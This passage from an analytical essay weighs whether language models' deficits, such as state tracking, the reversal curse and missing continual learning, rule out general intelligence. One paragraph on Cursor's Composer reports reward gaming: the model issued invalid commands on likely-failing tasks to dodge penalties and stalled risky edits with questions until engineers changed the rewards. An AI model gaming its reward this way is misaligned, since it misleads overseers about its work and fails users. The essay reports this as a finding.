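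Practice on similar puzzles is harder to assess. *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that the leading models' reasoning still depended on how well their training had covered the relevant knowledge, and that this led to new forms of contamination. Contamination ordinarily means that test questions have leaked into the training data, but a developer can also produce thousands of puzzles in the same style and train a model on them. The model could then do well on the hidden puzzles because their style was familiar.

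Such practice fixes the deficit if the critic meant that models can't solve puzzles of this sort, just as it would in a person. If the critic meant that they can't cope with unfamiliar problems, practice doesn't settle the question, because it makes the puzzles familiar. The drop in o3's score from 53% on the first version to 3% on harder puzzles of the same general type suggests that what it had learned for the first version was of little use on the harder ones.

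Zhang and colleagues checked statistically for leaked questions by comparing models released before and after a 2025 mathematics competition. They used scores on an older mathematics test to predict each model's score on the competition problems. The later models did slightly better than predicted, but with 90 models the difference could easily have been chance. A check like this might detect leaked problems, but not practice on similar ones, which would probably improve scores on both tests.

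In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train models of different sizes in the same way, then test them on a kind of puzzle invented after the training. If scores rose with size, that would show that larger size itself improved performance. Companies have little commercial reason to run this experiment with their largest models.

### What a survey of researchers can show

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, so such doubts were common among people who work on AI.

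The result is weaker evidence about what scaling will do. The respondents answered before most of the ARC-AGI gains. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Two respondents could give opposite answers because one was thinking of larger text predictors and the other of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, even if they agreed about both. Many respondents had presumably read the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be.

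Experts can doubt AGI in general without predicting which ability will stay missing, so no single test result could show the 76% to be wrong, and a system's failure on any particular test would barely support them. Experts' opinions are more informative when they include predictions specific enough to be proven wrong.

### Who moved the goalposts?

Chen and colleagues accuse critics of retreating to a new test each time AI systems pass the last one. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the writer's friend makes the same complaint. He thinks most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's systems humanlike or even superhuman.

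Critics can answer that systems show the same deficit on each new test, and that success on the previous test only hid it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that people who equate AGI with benchmark scores mistake increasingly sophisticated approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself.

The ARC-AGI scores give the critics some support. Claude Opus 5 solved 90.4% of the second version's puzzles but scored only 30.2% on the third version's games. If it had solved the puzzles through a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, we would expect a higher score on the games. But the games also require exploring, choosing goals and planning over many moves, so the low score may reflect a different deficit. A critic could test whether the old deficit remains by giving the same model static puzzles in a completely new style. If the model failed those too, the critic would have a good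 case.

Replacing a test that systems have passed is not dishonest. ARC Prize says openly that its tests are meant to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When it launched the third version of its test, it also said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI.

Still, a test designed around what current systems can't do will begin with low scores however capable those systems are. The 0.50% score at launch was low partly because the designers had succeeded in finding a weakness, so it is poor evidence of how many weaknesses remained. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Few people would do well on a demanding test of either, so a machine's failure wouldn't by itself count against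 its general intelligence.

The Effective Altruism Forum post on o3 treats the 3% score as clear evidence that AI models have far less than human-level general intelligence, but says that a human-level score would not be evidence that they have it. This position is consistent if the ability is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, though defenders may feel that they can't win under these terms. Similarly, failing an eye test shows that someone isn't fit to drive, but passing it doesn't show that he can drive. Once a system has overcome a deficit, however, a critic who still denies that it is generally intelligent has to name another ability that it lacks.

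### Defining the deficit in advance

These disputes would be easier to settle if critics defined the deficit beforehand and said what result would show that it was gone. Suppose a critic claims that a language model can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. After the model's release, she asks designers who don't work for an AI company to create three very different kinds of game. She announces which harness the model will use and how much it may spend, and a sample of people plays the games under the same conditions. If the model matches the median person on all three kinds, she will accept that the deficit is gone.

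The model can't have practised on the games because they are new, and practice on one format won't be enough because the games differ in kind. The human sample keeps the critic from demanding what most people can't do. Fixing the harness in advance prevents later disputes about it.

Defenders should make a similar commitment. A defender who predicts that larger models will close the gap could agree to give up that prediction if three further generations, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, show almost no improvement on such games. The test needs several generations because one or two scores are compatible with very different ceilings, as the invented example showed. After giving up the prediction about training compute, he could still expect a new training method to work, but he would have to say which one and what result he expected.

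ARC Prize came close to following this procedure with one of its own predictions. Before launching the third test, it hypothesised that efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, and that even a system that solved a game might need many more moves than a person. In the runs with OpenAI's context management, Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, and ARC Prize published this result alongside its original prediction. A critic could still ask for the same result on the Standard harness, but naming the harness in the prediction would have avoided that argument.

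## Architecture or training: where a deficit comes from

Test scores from past models may suggest that a deficit will last, but they don't explain why it exists. Someone who knows the cause can say what change would remove the deficit. Critics often also treat failures caused by the architecture as fundamental and those caused by training as temporary.

### Five sources of a deficit

A language model's failure at a task can have at least five sources. Researchers can find out which is responsible by changing one at a time and holding the others fixed.

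| Source | What goes wrong | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | No setting of the weights would produce the right answers | The design of the network |
| Search | Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them | The training procedure, such as its starting point or length |
| Data | The training examples lack the knowledge or skill | The examples |
| Objective | Training rewards something other than the ability | What earns the reward |
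| Deployment | The weights are adequate, but the conditions of use get in the way | The time, instructions or tools the model gets |

If one change removes the deficit, a different change might have removed it too. A cake that didn't rise might have risen with more baking powder or with a hotter oven. If the deficit remains after the change, the change may have been too small, or the model may have had two problems.

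Experiments also can't prove that an architecture is incapable of something, because a network that fails might have succeeded with different weights. Ruling that out requires a mathematical proof, which researchers have for a simple puzzle.

### Five balls and a fixed number of layers

In one puzzle, five balls start in a row in the order A B C D E, and the task is to read a list of swaps and state the final row, which can be any of 120 possible orders. Swapping the balls in places 1 and 3 gives C B A D E, and then swapping those in places 3 and 5 gives C B E D A. The order of the swaps matters, because doing the same two in reverse gives E B A D C.

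*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the same state-tracking problem arises in following a chess game from the start and end squares of each move, running a computer program, and keeping track of who has what in a story. A model that couldn't solve this problem by any method would have a fairly broad deficit.

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the words in the input at once, using the results of the layer below. A longer text adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. A 32-layer model therefore performs 32 rounds of calculation before it starts its answer, whether the list has three swaps or three million.

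The layers could save time by combining swaps in pairs. The first round merges swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, and the next round merges the results. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough sequence of swaps needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

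Some tracking problems have a shortcut. To find out whether a light is on after many flips of a switch, it is enough to know whether the number of flips is odd, and a network can count them all at once. More complicated shortcuts exist for rows of up to four balls. For five, a widely held conjecture in complexity theory implies that there is none. It is written

TC⁰ ≠ NC¹

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The gates are simple, though some can count. In NC¹, each gate takes only a few inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-ball puzzle is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC¹.

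Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's arithmetic, in bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. If the conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the puzzle in one pass for lists of every length, whatever its weights.

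### How soon the limit bites

This result doesn't apply to short lists. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate that 32 layers are enough for a large family of tracking problems, including this one, on inputs of up to 107 symbols. Every four extra layers double that length, so 80 layers can handle 440,000 symbols. Suitable weights therefore exist for inputs of these lengths, but training may not find them.

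In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), He, Fan and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the puzzle that uses 60 of the 120 rearrangements, giving them the correct running result at every position during training. Networks with two layers tracked about 8 rearrangements, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110. Depth was clearly the constraint, though the eight-layer networks tracked as many rearrangements as the general calculation guarantees for 32 layers.

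Another puzzle from He and colleagues also has 60 possible states, but its structure allows a shortcut. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, a 2025 paper on transformers that reuse their layers, cites a proof that transformers of fixed depth can simulate every puzzle of this kind. Yet the networks that He and colleagues trained to answer in one pass got only a quarter of the answers right on lists of 128 steps. The architecture allowed a perfect score, so the failure came from training.

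To isolate the effect of architecture, Merrill and colleagues trained networks of different designs on the same puzzles. A recurrent network, which updates a running state as it reads each item, learned the five-object puzzle with a single layer, however long the list. Transformers and two state-space models needed more layers as the lists grew. State-space models are a newer design that also carries a running state but updates it by a more restricted rule. When they loosened that rule so that each input could fully determine the update, a single layer was enough for the state-space models too.

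### Writing down each state

A transformer can overcome the limit without a change to its design if it is allowed to write down intermediate results. It reads the last row it wrote and the next swap on the list, works out the new row and writes it down. In the example above, it would write C B A D E and then C B E D A. Each new row becomes part of the input for the next step, so a list of a thousand swaps gets at least a thousand passes through the network instead of one. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that n + 1 written steps are enough for a list of n items.

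*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more generally that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem a circuit with T gates can. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, a model that writes its steps can solve puzzles like the five balls with only one or two layers.

He and colleagues tested whether their small models needed the content of what they wrote. The models solved the 60-row puzzle perfectly at every length tested when they could write out each running result. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained to write only every second result, or fewer, also did no better than guessing.

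The proven limit on the network is therefore not a limit on the system, because the proof covers only a model that must answer at once. A person who had to answer at a glance would also lose track of a thousand swaps. Letting the model write out its own steps changes how it is deployed. The model still does the task itself, since nobody else supplies those steps.

The proof also doesn't explain every failure on the puzzle. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) reports a test in which an open model with 27 billion weights had to combine just two rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 right, and it usually repeated the latest rearrangement as its answer. With written steps, it got 96 of 100. A single pass can combine two rearrangements, so the architectural limit can't have caused these failures. The model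 had evidently not learned in training to combine them without writing out the steps.

Some of the strongest models can track very long lists when they reason in writing. Lee gave ten models documents describing a thousand room swaps among five people and asked where everyone ended up. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all five documents of this length, but four of the ten models solved none. Sonnet typically wrote about 3,100 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000. Lee, whose company develops a rival method, also had seven models list the swaps while an ordinary program combined them, and all seven solved every document. The models could therefore read the swaps correctly, so at least some of the failures came from combining them.

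In a long written calculation, one uncorrected error spoils everything after it. If each step has an independent chance e of going wrong, a calculation of n steps comes out right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A thousand-step calculation therefore comes out right 37% of the time with an error rate of one in a thousand, and 90% of the time with a rate of one in ten thousand. Better training can reduce the error rate without changing the architecture.

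### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues found that models often couldn't name a celebrity when given the name of the celebrity's parent. This failure, called the reversal curse, shows how hard it can be to attribute a deficit to architecture or training alone.

A model that predicts text from left to right assigns a sentence of L tokens the probability

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

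where each factor is the probability of a token given those before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) uses this formula to explain the failure. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but does nothing directly to make A more likely after B. The data are partly responsible, because they present the fact in one order. The objective is too, because it rewards prediction in only one direction.

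Researchers have since reduced the curse by changing either one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared objectives in which the model fills in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Models did better on reversed questions if they sometimes had to fill in the name the question asks for during training. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports reducing the curse by adding regularization to the training data, even in a one-layer transformer. If that result holds up, the ordinary left-to-right design does not prevent a model from learning the reversal.

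These repairs should satisfy a critic who only wanted correct answers, but one who thinks understanding requires a single record of each fact, usable in both directions, can still object. Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign of such records in their models, which seemed to store "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. The critic would then have to show that people have such records. Most people can recite the alphabet easily but stumble when they try it backwards, and students who learn foreign words in one direction are often slower in the other.

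In their 2023 paper *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues argued that the training objective has a wider effect. They found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher more accurately when the hidden message was a likely sentence, even though the decoding rule was the same. A tendency to predict likely text would produce this pattern. They later tested OpenAI's o1, whose training also rewarded successful reasoning. It did much better than GPT-4, especially on rare versions of familiar tasks, but it still did better when the answer was likely. The change of objective probably helped, but o1 differed from GPT-4 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that change.

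### Deadlines in small models

Another study tested its claim that a deficit was architectural by training the models further. Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, asked models with 2.8 to 8 billion weights whether there was still time to act. In one scenario, a hazardous-materials team must deploy within 20 minutes of an alert, and the alert came 25 minutes ago. Three models answered every question correctly when the wording was conversational, but scored between 37.5% and 75% when the instructions were more rigid.

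Marín then trained five models on 200 invented examples without changing their architecture. The test had only eight scenarios, so each was worth 12.5 points.

| Model | Before | After | Change in scenarios answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 62.5% | +3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 87.5% | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.5% | 75% | +1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 37.5% | 50% | +1 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 75% | 50% | −2 |

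Marín concludes in the study's introduction that models can learn the skill, but in the abstract that they can't learn it reliably from text prediction and need new architectural mechanisms. The results better support the first conclusion. Transformers with perfect scores on one wording can evidently compare an elapsed time with a deadline, and four of the five models improved with more examples. The evidence is weak in either direction, though, because a gain of one scenario in eight could be luck. Marín also didn't build the proposed architecture, so the study can't show that it would have done better.

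### Theorems that prove too much

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to have proved much more general limits. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, they list five failures that they say persist however large language models become: hallucination, poor use of long contexts, weak reasoning, unreliable use of retrieved documents, and poor coordination of text with images. Their argument that hallucination will persist rests on mathematical theorems.

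The first theorem assumes that a program can list all the models in question, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and that each model answers every input. The inputs are also listed, as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The proof then defines the "true" answer to each input to be different from the answer given by the model in the same place on the list. If h₀ answers "yes" to s₀, for example, the true answer to s₀ is "no". Every model is therefore wrong at least once, and the theorem counts any wrong answer as a hallucination.

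The reasoning validly shows that for every such list of models, someone can define a set of right answers that none of them matches. It doesn't show that any of the models is wrong about actual questions in history, medicine or arithmetic. Since a program can compute the constructed answers, a program outside the list gets all of them right.

The same construction works on people. If a computer could in principle reproduce what a person's brain does, the list can include that person's answers, and the theorem then implies that she gets some question wrong. Even if no computer could, someone could wait for her answer to a question and define the correct answer as the opposite.

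Mohsin and colleagues also present a theorem about a real mathematical problem, deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case, so any program that always answers yes or no makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and obtain the program Turing proved impossible.

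This theorem applies to every computable system, including the human brain if it is computable. It also assumes that the system must answer yes or no. A system that may say "I don't know" could run each program for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops and otherwise decline to answer. It would leave many questions unanswered but never give a false answer. Mohsin and colleagues reasonably count a refusal as incompleteness, which is different from hallucination.

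Their arguments from limited capacity have a similar reach. A finite model can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and neither can a finite brain. Nor can anyone know how a coin landed without some evidence of the result. (The printed proof that each model fails infinitely often contains a slip. It picks the model for input k by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so it guarantees only one failure per model. A list that returns to each model again and again would repair it.)

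Mohsin and colleagues stress that these theorems hold for any architecture or training method. The theorems therefore can't be used to distinguish machines from people. A critic who argues that a system can't be generally intelligent because it must sometimes be wrong has to say the same of people. The critic could reply that brains do something no computer can do, but the argument would then depend entirely on that claim, which would need its own evidence.

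The five-ball theorem doesn't have this problem, because recurrent networks escape the limit it places on transformers. Some claims by Mohsin and colleagues also avoid the problem. Mohsin and colleagues attribute the poor use of long contexts partly to training that includes few very long texts, and weak reasoning partly to an objective that rewards plausible continuations over valid ones. These explanations concern particular systems and could be right. But developers can change the texts and the objective, so the explanations don't prove that scaling and better training will fail.

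### Does an architectural cause make a deficit principled?

A critic might still argue that only a deficit in the architecture can be a principled reason to deny that a system has general intelligence, because the architecture is part of what the system is, while a gap in training results from how it happened to be trained.

Developers change architectures as well as training, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Besides the networks that Merrill and colleagues tested, there are looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that such a model can solve the five-ball puzzle for a list of any length if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the length. A critic can fairly answer that a redesigned network is a new system and the old one still has the deficit, but retraining on better data also produces a network with new weights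 and leaves the old one unchanged.

Gaps in the data can also be permanent. If the last speaker of a language died without leaving any record of it, no model will ever learn that language, whatever its architecture. This deficit is as lasting as any mathematical limit, yet nobody would take it as evidence that a system lacked general intelligence. The limit on tracking swaps in one pass is proven, assuming the conjecture holds, but a user can get around it by letting the model write out intermediate steps.

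The cause of a deficit helps developers estimate how hard it will be to repair. A change in deployment may take minutes, and adding examples may take days. A new architecture usually means training a model from the beginning, and the new design may be slower to train. Recurrent networks solve the five-ball puzzle easily, but they process text one step at a time, which makes it harder to divide the work among many processors. Developers might reasonably decide that the repair isn't worthwhile.

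Whether a deficit comes from architecture or training doesn't affect whether general intelligence requires the missing ability, so a narrow deficit doesn't rule out general intelligence just because its cause is architectural. People born blind because of the structure of their eyes are no less intelligent than people who lost their sight in an accident.

Architecture can also be evidence about whether a system has an ability that it seems to have. Millière and Rathkopf warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a machine lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas one that has only memorised a table of sums fails on any sum outside the table. Lee cites evidence that trained models often learn shortcuts for tracking problems, which work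 at the lengths used in training but fail at longer ones. A critic who finds such a shortcut has good reason to doubt the ability despite perfect test scores, and can check by giving the model a longer list.

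## The strongest candidate: not learning after training

Of the deficits that critics cite, the lack of continual learning most plausibly rules out general intelligence. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills from ordinary use and keeping them. A new employee who writes a poor report on Monday will usually do better by Friday, but a language model normally starts every conversation from the same point unless the software around it has saved something from earlier ones.

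### What is missing

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from office work, describes learning as a change to two things at once:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θₙ is the model's weights after n rounds of learning, sₙ is whatever the harness has stored outside them, such as notes, and eₙ is the experience available to learn from. The update rule U turns these into new weights and new stored material. In most products θ doesn't change during use, so anything the system retains from experience has to be stored in s.

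Models do learn within a session. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes writing an essay with a model. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but it began to make good ones after he showed it his own rewrite. It lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Burnell and colleagues count failing to take in information as a failure of learning, and losing it later as a failure of memory. By that standard, Patel's model had mainly a memory problem.

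Hendrycks and colleagues give four of the ten points in their memory-storage tests for associations, such as a user's preferences or the steps of a procedure, three for the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. A system could pass many of these tests by saving notes and still not get better at its work.

### Why the weights stay fixed

In 1989, researchers showed that training a network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a network with only two weights, a and b. Suppose the network answers one question with a + b, where the right answer is 1, and another with a alone, where the right answer is 0.

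Both weights start at zero. Training on the first question raises them equally until a = b = 0.5. Training on the other question then lowers a to 0 but doesn't change b, because b has no effect on that answer. The network's answer to the first question falls from 1 to 0.5, which undoes half of the earlier training. The weights a = 0 and b = 1 would answer both questions correctly, and training would approach them if it kept alternating between the questions.

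Researchers call this kind of mixing replay. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* says developers can also either limit how far training moves the weights that matter most to old skills or add capacity for new skills. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that a popular way to add capacity is to attach a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to a frozen model. Adapters work for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

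The article also says that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. A reader called this an exaggeration, because developers can continue training an existing model and mix in some of the older data. Continued training is still slow and expensive compared with telling a colleague something once.

The problem is harder because many users share one set of weights. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, so private copies for a million users would take up two million terabytes. If all the users changed the shared weights instead, hostile users could teach the model to be racist, and one customer's secrets might appear in another's answers.

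The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests done before release may no longer be valid. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that customers trust a model partly because they expect what worked yesterday to work today.

Companies therefore keep weights fixed partly by choice. They might do so even if researchers solved the problem of forgetting, and a product's failure to learn would then be poor evidence of what such networks can do.

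### What notes and long contexts achieve

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI systems improve with experience on six kinds of task. In one of them, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and is rewarded more for using fewer. A system that remembers the database's quirks should need fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

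To separate learning from existing ability, they compared each system's reward when it kept its experience with its reward when it started every question afresh. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience brought:

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could still gain, or 25%. The best result was a gain of 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window. When the same model kept its own notes, its gain was 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost the most to run.

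These systems did learn from experience with their weights fixed, since a system that learned nothing would have a gain of zero. But they missed most of the possible improvement, although a person might not reach the maximum either. A common failure was to keep repeating an early mistake after feedback had shown that the answers were wrong, which is almost the opposite of catastrophic forgetting. The systems did better with the full history than with notes, which suggests that choosing what to write down is part of the difficulty, as it was for GPT-6 Astra when it could carry only notes from move to move.

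*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on longer assignments. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five jobs that someone in a particular role might do, and a system must pass each job to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the jobs and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* takes this as a sign that sustained learning is difficult for current systems.

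The totals are weaker evidence of that than they look, because one failed job ends the series. If a system has the same chance p of passing each job it reaches, it finishes a five-job series with probability p⁵ and passes an average of p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵ jobs. With p at 74.7%, it would finish 23% of the series and pass 45% of the jobs, which is close to the actual figures. Much of the apparent failure therefore comes from the rule for ending a series. The totals don't show how much the system learned, and if the later jobs are harder, a steady pass rate could hide some learning. Running the same system without its memory would help show whether it learned.

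The results on feedback are more informative. When systems failed a job, were told what was wrong and were given another try, the share of jobs passed rose by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness.

### Written skills

A harness can store skills as well as facts, if someone can put them into words. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies programming agents that write instructions for themselves after feedback, save them and read them again before later tasks. The model stays frozen. But a rule learned from one kind of bug may later enter the prompt for an unrelated kind, where it can do harm. Written memory therefore suffers from interference too, though deleting a bad note is much easier than finding a bad change among billions of weights.

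How much instructions help also depends on what the reader can already do. A recipe is enough for an experienced cook but not for someone who has never held a knife. A model may need only a note to follow a company's rules for invoices, because it can already write invoices. A note is less likely to help with a skill that needs practice, such as recognising a fault in a machine by its sound.

Products differ in how much the model itself decides what to save and reuse. *Continual Learning Exam* sets out five tiers of continual learning. In the lowest tier, fixed rules make these decisions, and in the next, the system makes them. The paper places products such as Claude Cowork and Codex in the lowest tier, with early signs of the next. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that deployed agents still repeat the same errors and can't reliably improve over long periods.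 It also distinguishes between testing whether an agent can retrieve a stored item and testing whether the agent's work improves, since a good retrieval score doesn't show improvement.

### Patel's argument from work

Patel argues that this deficit affects most jobs. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, and he rated them five out of ten at simple tasks such as tidying transcripts. His human editors had become very good by noticing what he and the audience liked. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

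Patel's best-known illustration is a saxophone lesson. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel says no student will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

The comparison is unfair to models in one respect. Each new student is a beginner, but each new session starts with a model that has the same extensive training and can read the previous session's notes in seconds. Playing the saxophone is also unusually hard to put into words. Patel has a better example from programming, where Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the session summary left out the reason for it. Fuller notes might fix that mistake, but the note-taker can't know in advance every reason that will matter.

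In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel adds the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees, but points out that the training would have to fit how that laboratory prepares its slides, and that the next small task would need its own training, whereas a person learns each task while doing the job.

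Patel also points out that AI companies pay to train models on particular programs such as Excel, which he thinks would be pointless if models were soon going to learn such things on the job. This is suggestive, but companies would still have a reason to teach common skills in advance. As Patel concedes, training a model once to use a spreadsheet is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. His argument is much stronger for knowledge that belongs to one company or client.

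The main evidence against him is how much systems with fixed weights already do. Transformer says that they have taken over software engineering, and quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that models without continual learning could still have "a transformational impact". Programming is a favourable case, however, because a newcomer can read the code, tests and comments to recover much of what earlier workers learned. Some other work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a client's unspoken preferences.

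The benchmarks can't show how broad the deficit is, because their designers chose tasks in which earlier experience helps. A better test would put an agent in a real job for six months and compare its work in the last week with that of an identical agent whose memory was erased every night. If the two did equally well, either the job didn't depend on experience or the agent had failed to learn from it. Whether a person improved over six months in the same job would show which explanation was right.

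### What longer contexts change

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage. A larger network's weights are still frozen after training, but the model may make better use of its context window and its notes.

Context windows have grown a great deal. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens, roughly 25 novels. An office assistant that took in 50,000 tokens a day of messages, documents and its own work would fill that window in 40 working days. Patel illustrates learning on the job with a video editor who knows Patel's preferences after six months. At the same rate, six months of work would come to more than six million tokens, not counting video.

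A window ten times as long would last more than a year and a half. That would solve the problem for many jobs if the model could also make good use of everything in the window. But a longer window alone wouldn't fix a weakness that Asawa and colleagues found in their tests, where models with the full history relied too much on recent examples and too little on older ones that still mattered.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects scaling to produce learning after training that is "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Testing this would require gain scores from several generations of models on the same tasks. But scale may make it harder for models to learn through changes to their weights, because there is some evidence that larger language models forget more when developers retrain them.

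Other forecasts differ widely. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The results from June and October don't yet confirm his prediction. Patel expected companies to release an early version in 2026 and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

### Attempts to update the weights in use

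Researchers have several designs for models that keep changing after training. In test-time training, the system turns its input into a small training exercise and adjusts some of its weights. For example, it might train on predicting parts of a long document before answering questions about it. This counts towards continual learning only if the useful adjustments remain for later sessions.

Patel imagines a self-adapting model that would go further by turning a user's general criticism into practice problems and training on them. He thinks this would be very hard to build and doubts it would work for many kinds of task, because much of what users want is difficult to turn into problems with checkable answers.

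Google's Titans design, published in December 2024, puts a small memory network beside a larger frozen one. The small network changes its own weights when its input is surprising, while the larger one keeps its original knowledge. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, updates different parts of a network at different speeds. The faster parts respond to the immediate context while the slower parts preserve stable patterns, so new information disturbs less of the old.

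Google built a model called Hope to demonstrate Nested Learning, with versions of 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. According to IBM, it predicted text better than a standard transformer, and it outperformed rivals such as Mamba 2 at finding a particular item in a long text. Those results are useful, but they don't show whether a model can learn a job. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models probably just forget a little less. He said a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and add what it learned without damaging what it already knew. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the Nested Learning paper, also doubted that his method was enough.

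At least one company already updates a model's weights from ordinary use. Cursor, which makes programming software, does this with its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result for lost abilities and releases it if it passes.

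In a comparison between versions, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor had earlier applied the method to Tab, which suggests code as the programmer types. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. All these figures come from Cursor, and the improvements to Composer are small.

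Composer also learned unwanted habits. The training program originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both habits and changed the rewards. A model that learned without such supervision might have kept these habits.

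Composer's updates are lasting and come from real work, so they meet part of the definition of continual learning. But they pool many users' reactions, so if one programmer explains an odd rule in her company's code, the next version is unlikely to have learned it. A note in her harness could preserve the rule, but it wouldn't make the model more skilled. An employee can learn the rule and also get better at the work, usually from far fewer examples. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations, which would narrow this gap.

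### Henry Molaison

The closest human comparison is Henry Molaison. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes more gradually. For the remaining 55 years of his life, Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. Two years after the operation, he scored 112 on an intelligence test where the average score is 100. He could converse and reason about what was in front of him, but he depended on other people's care until he died.

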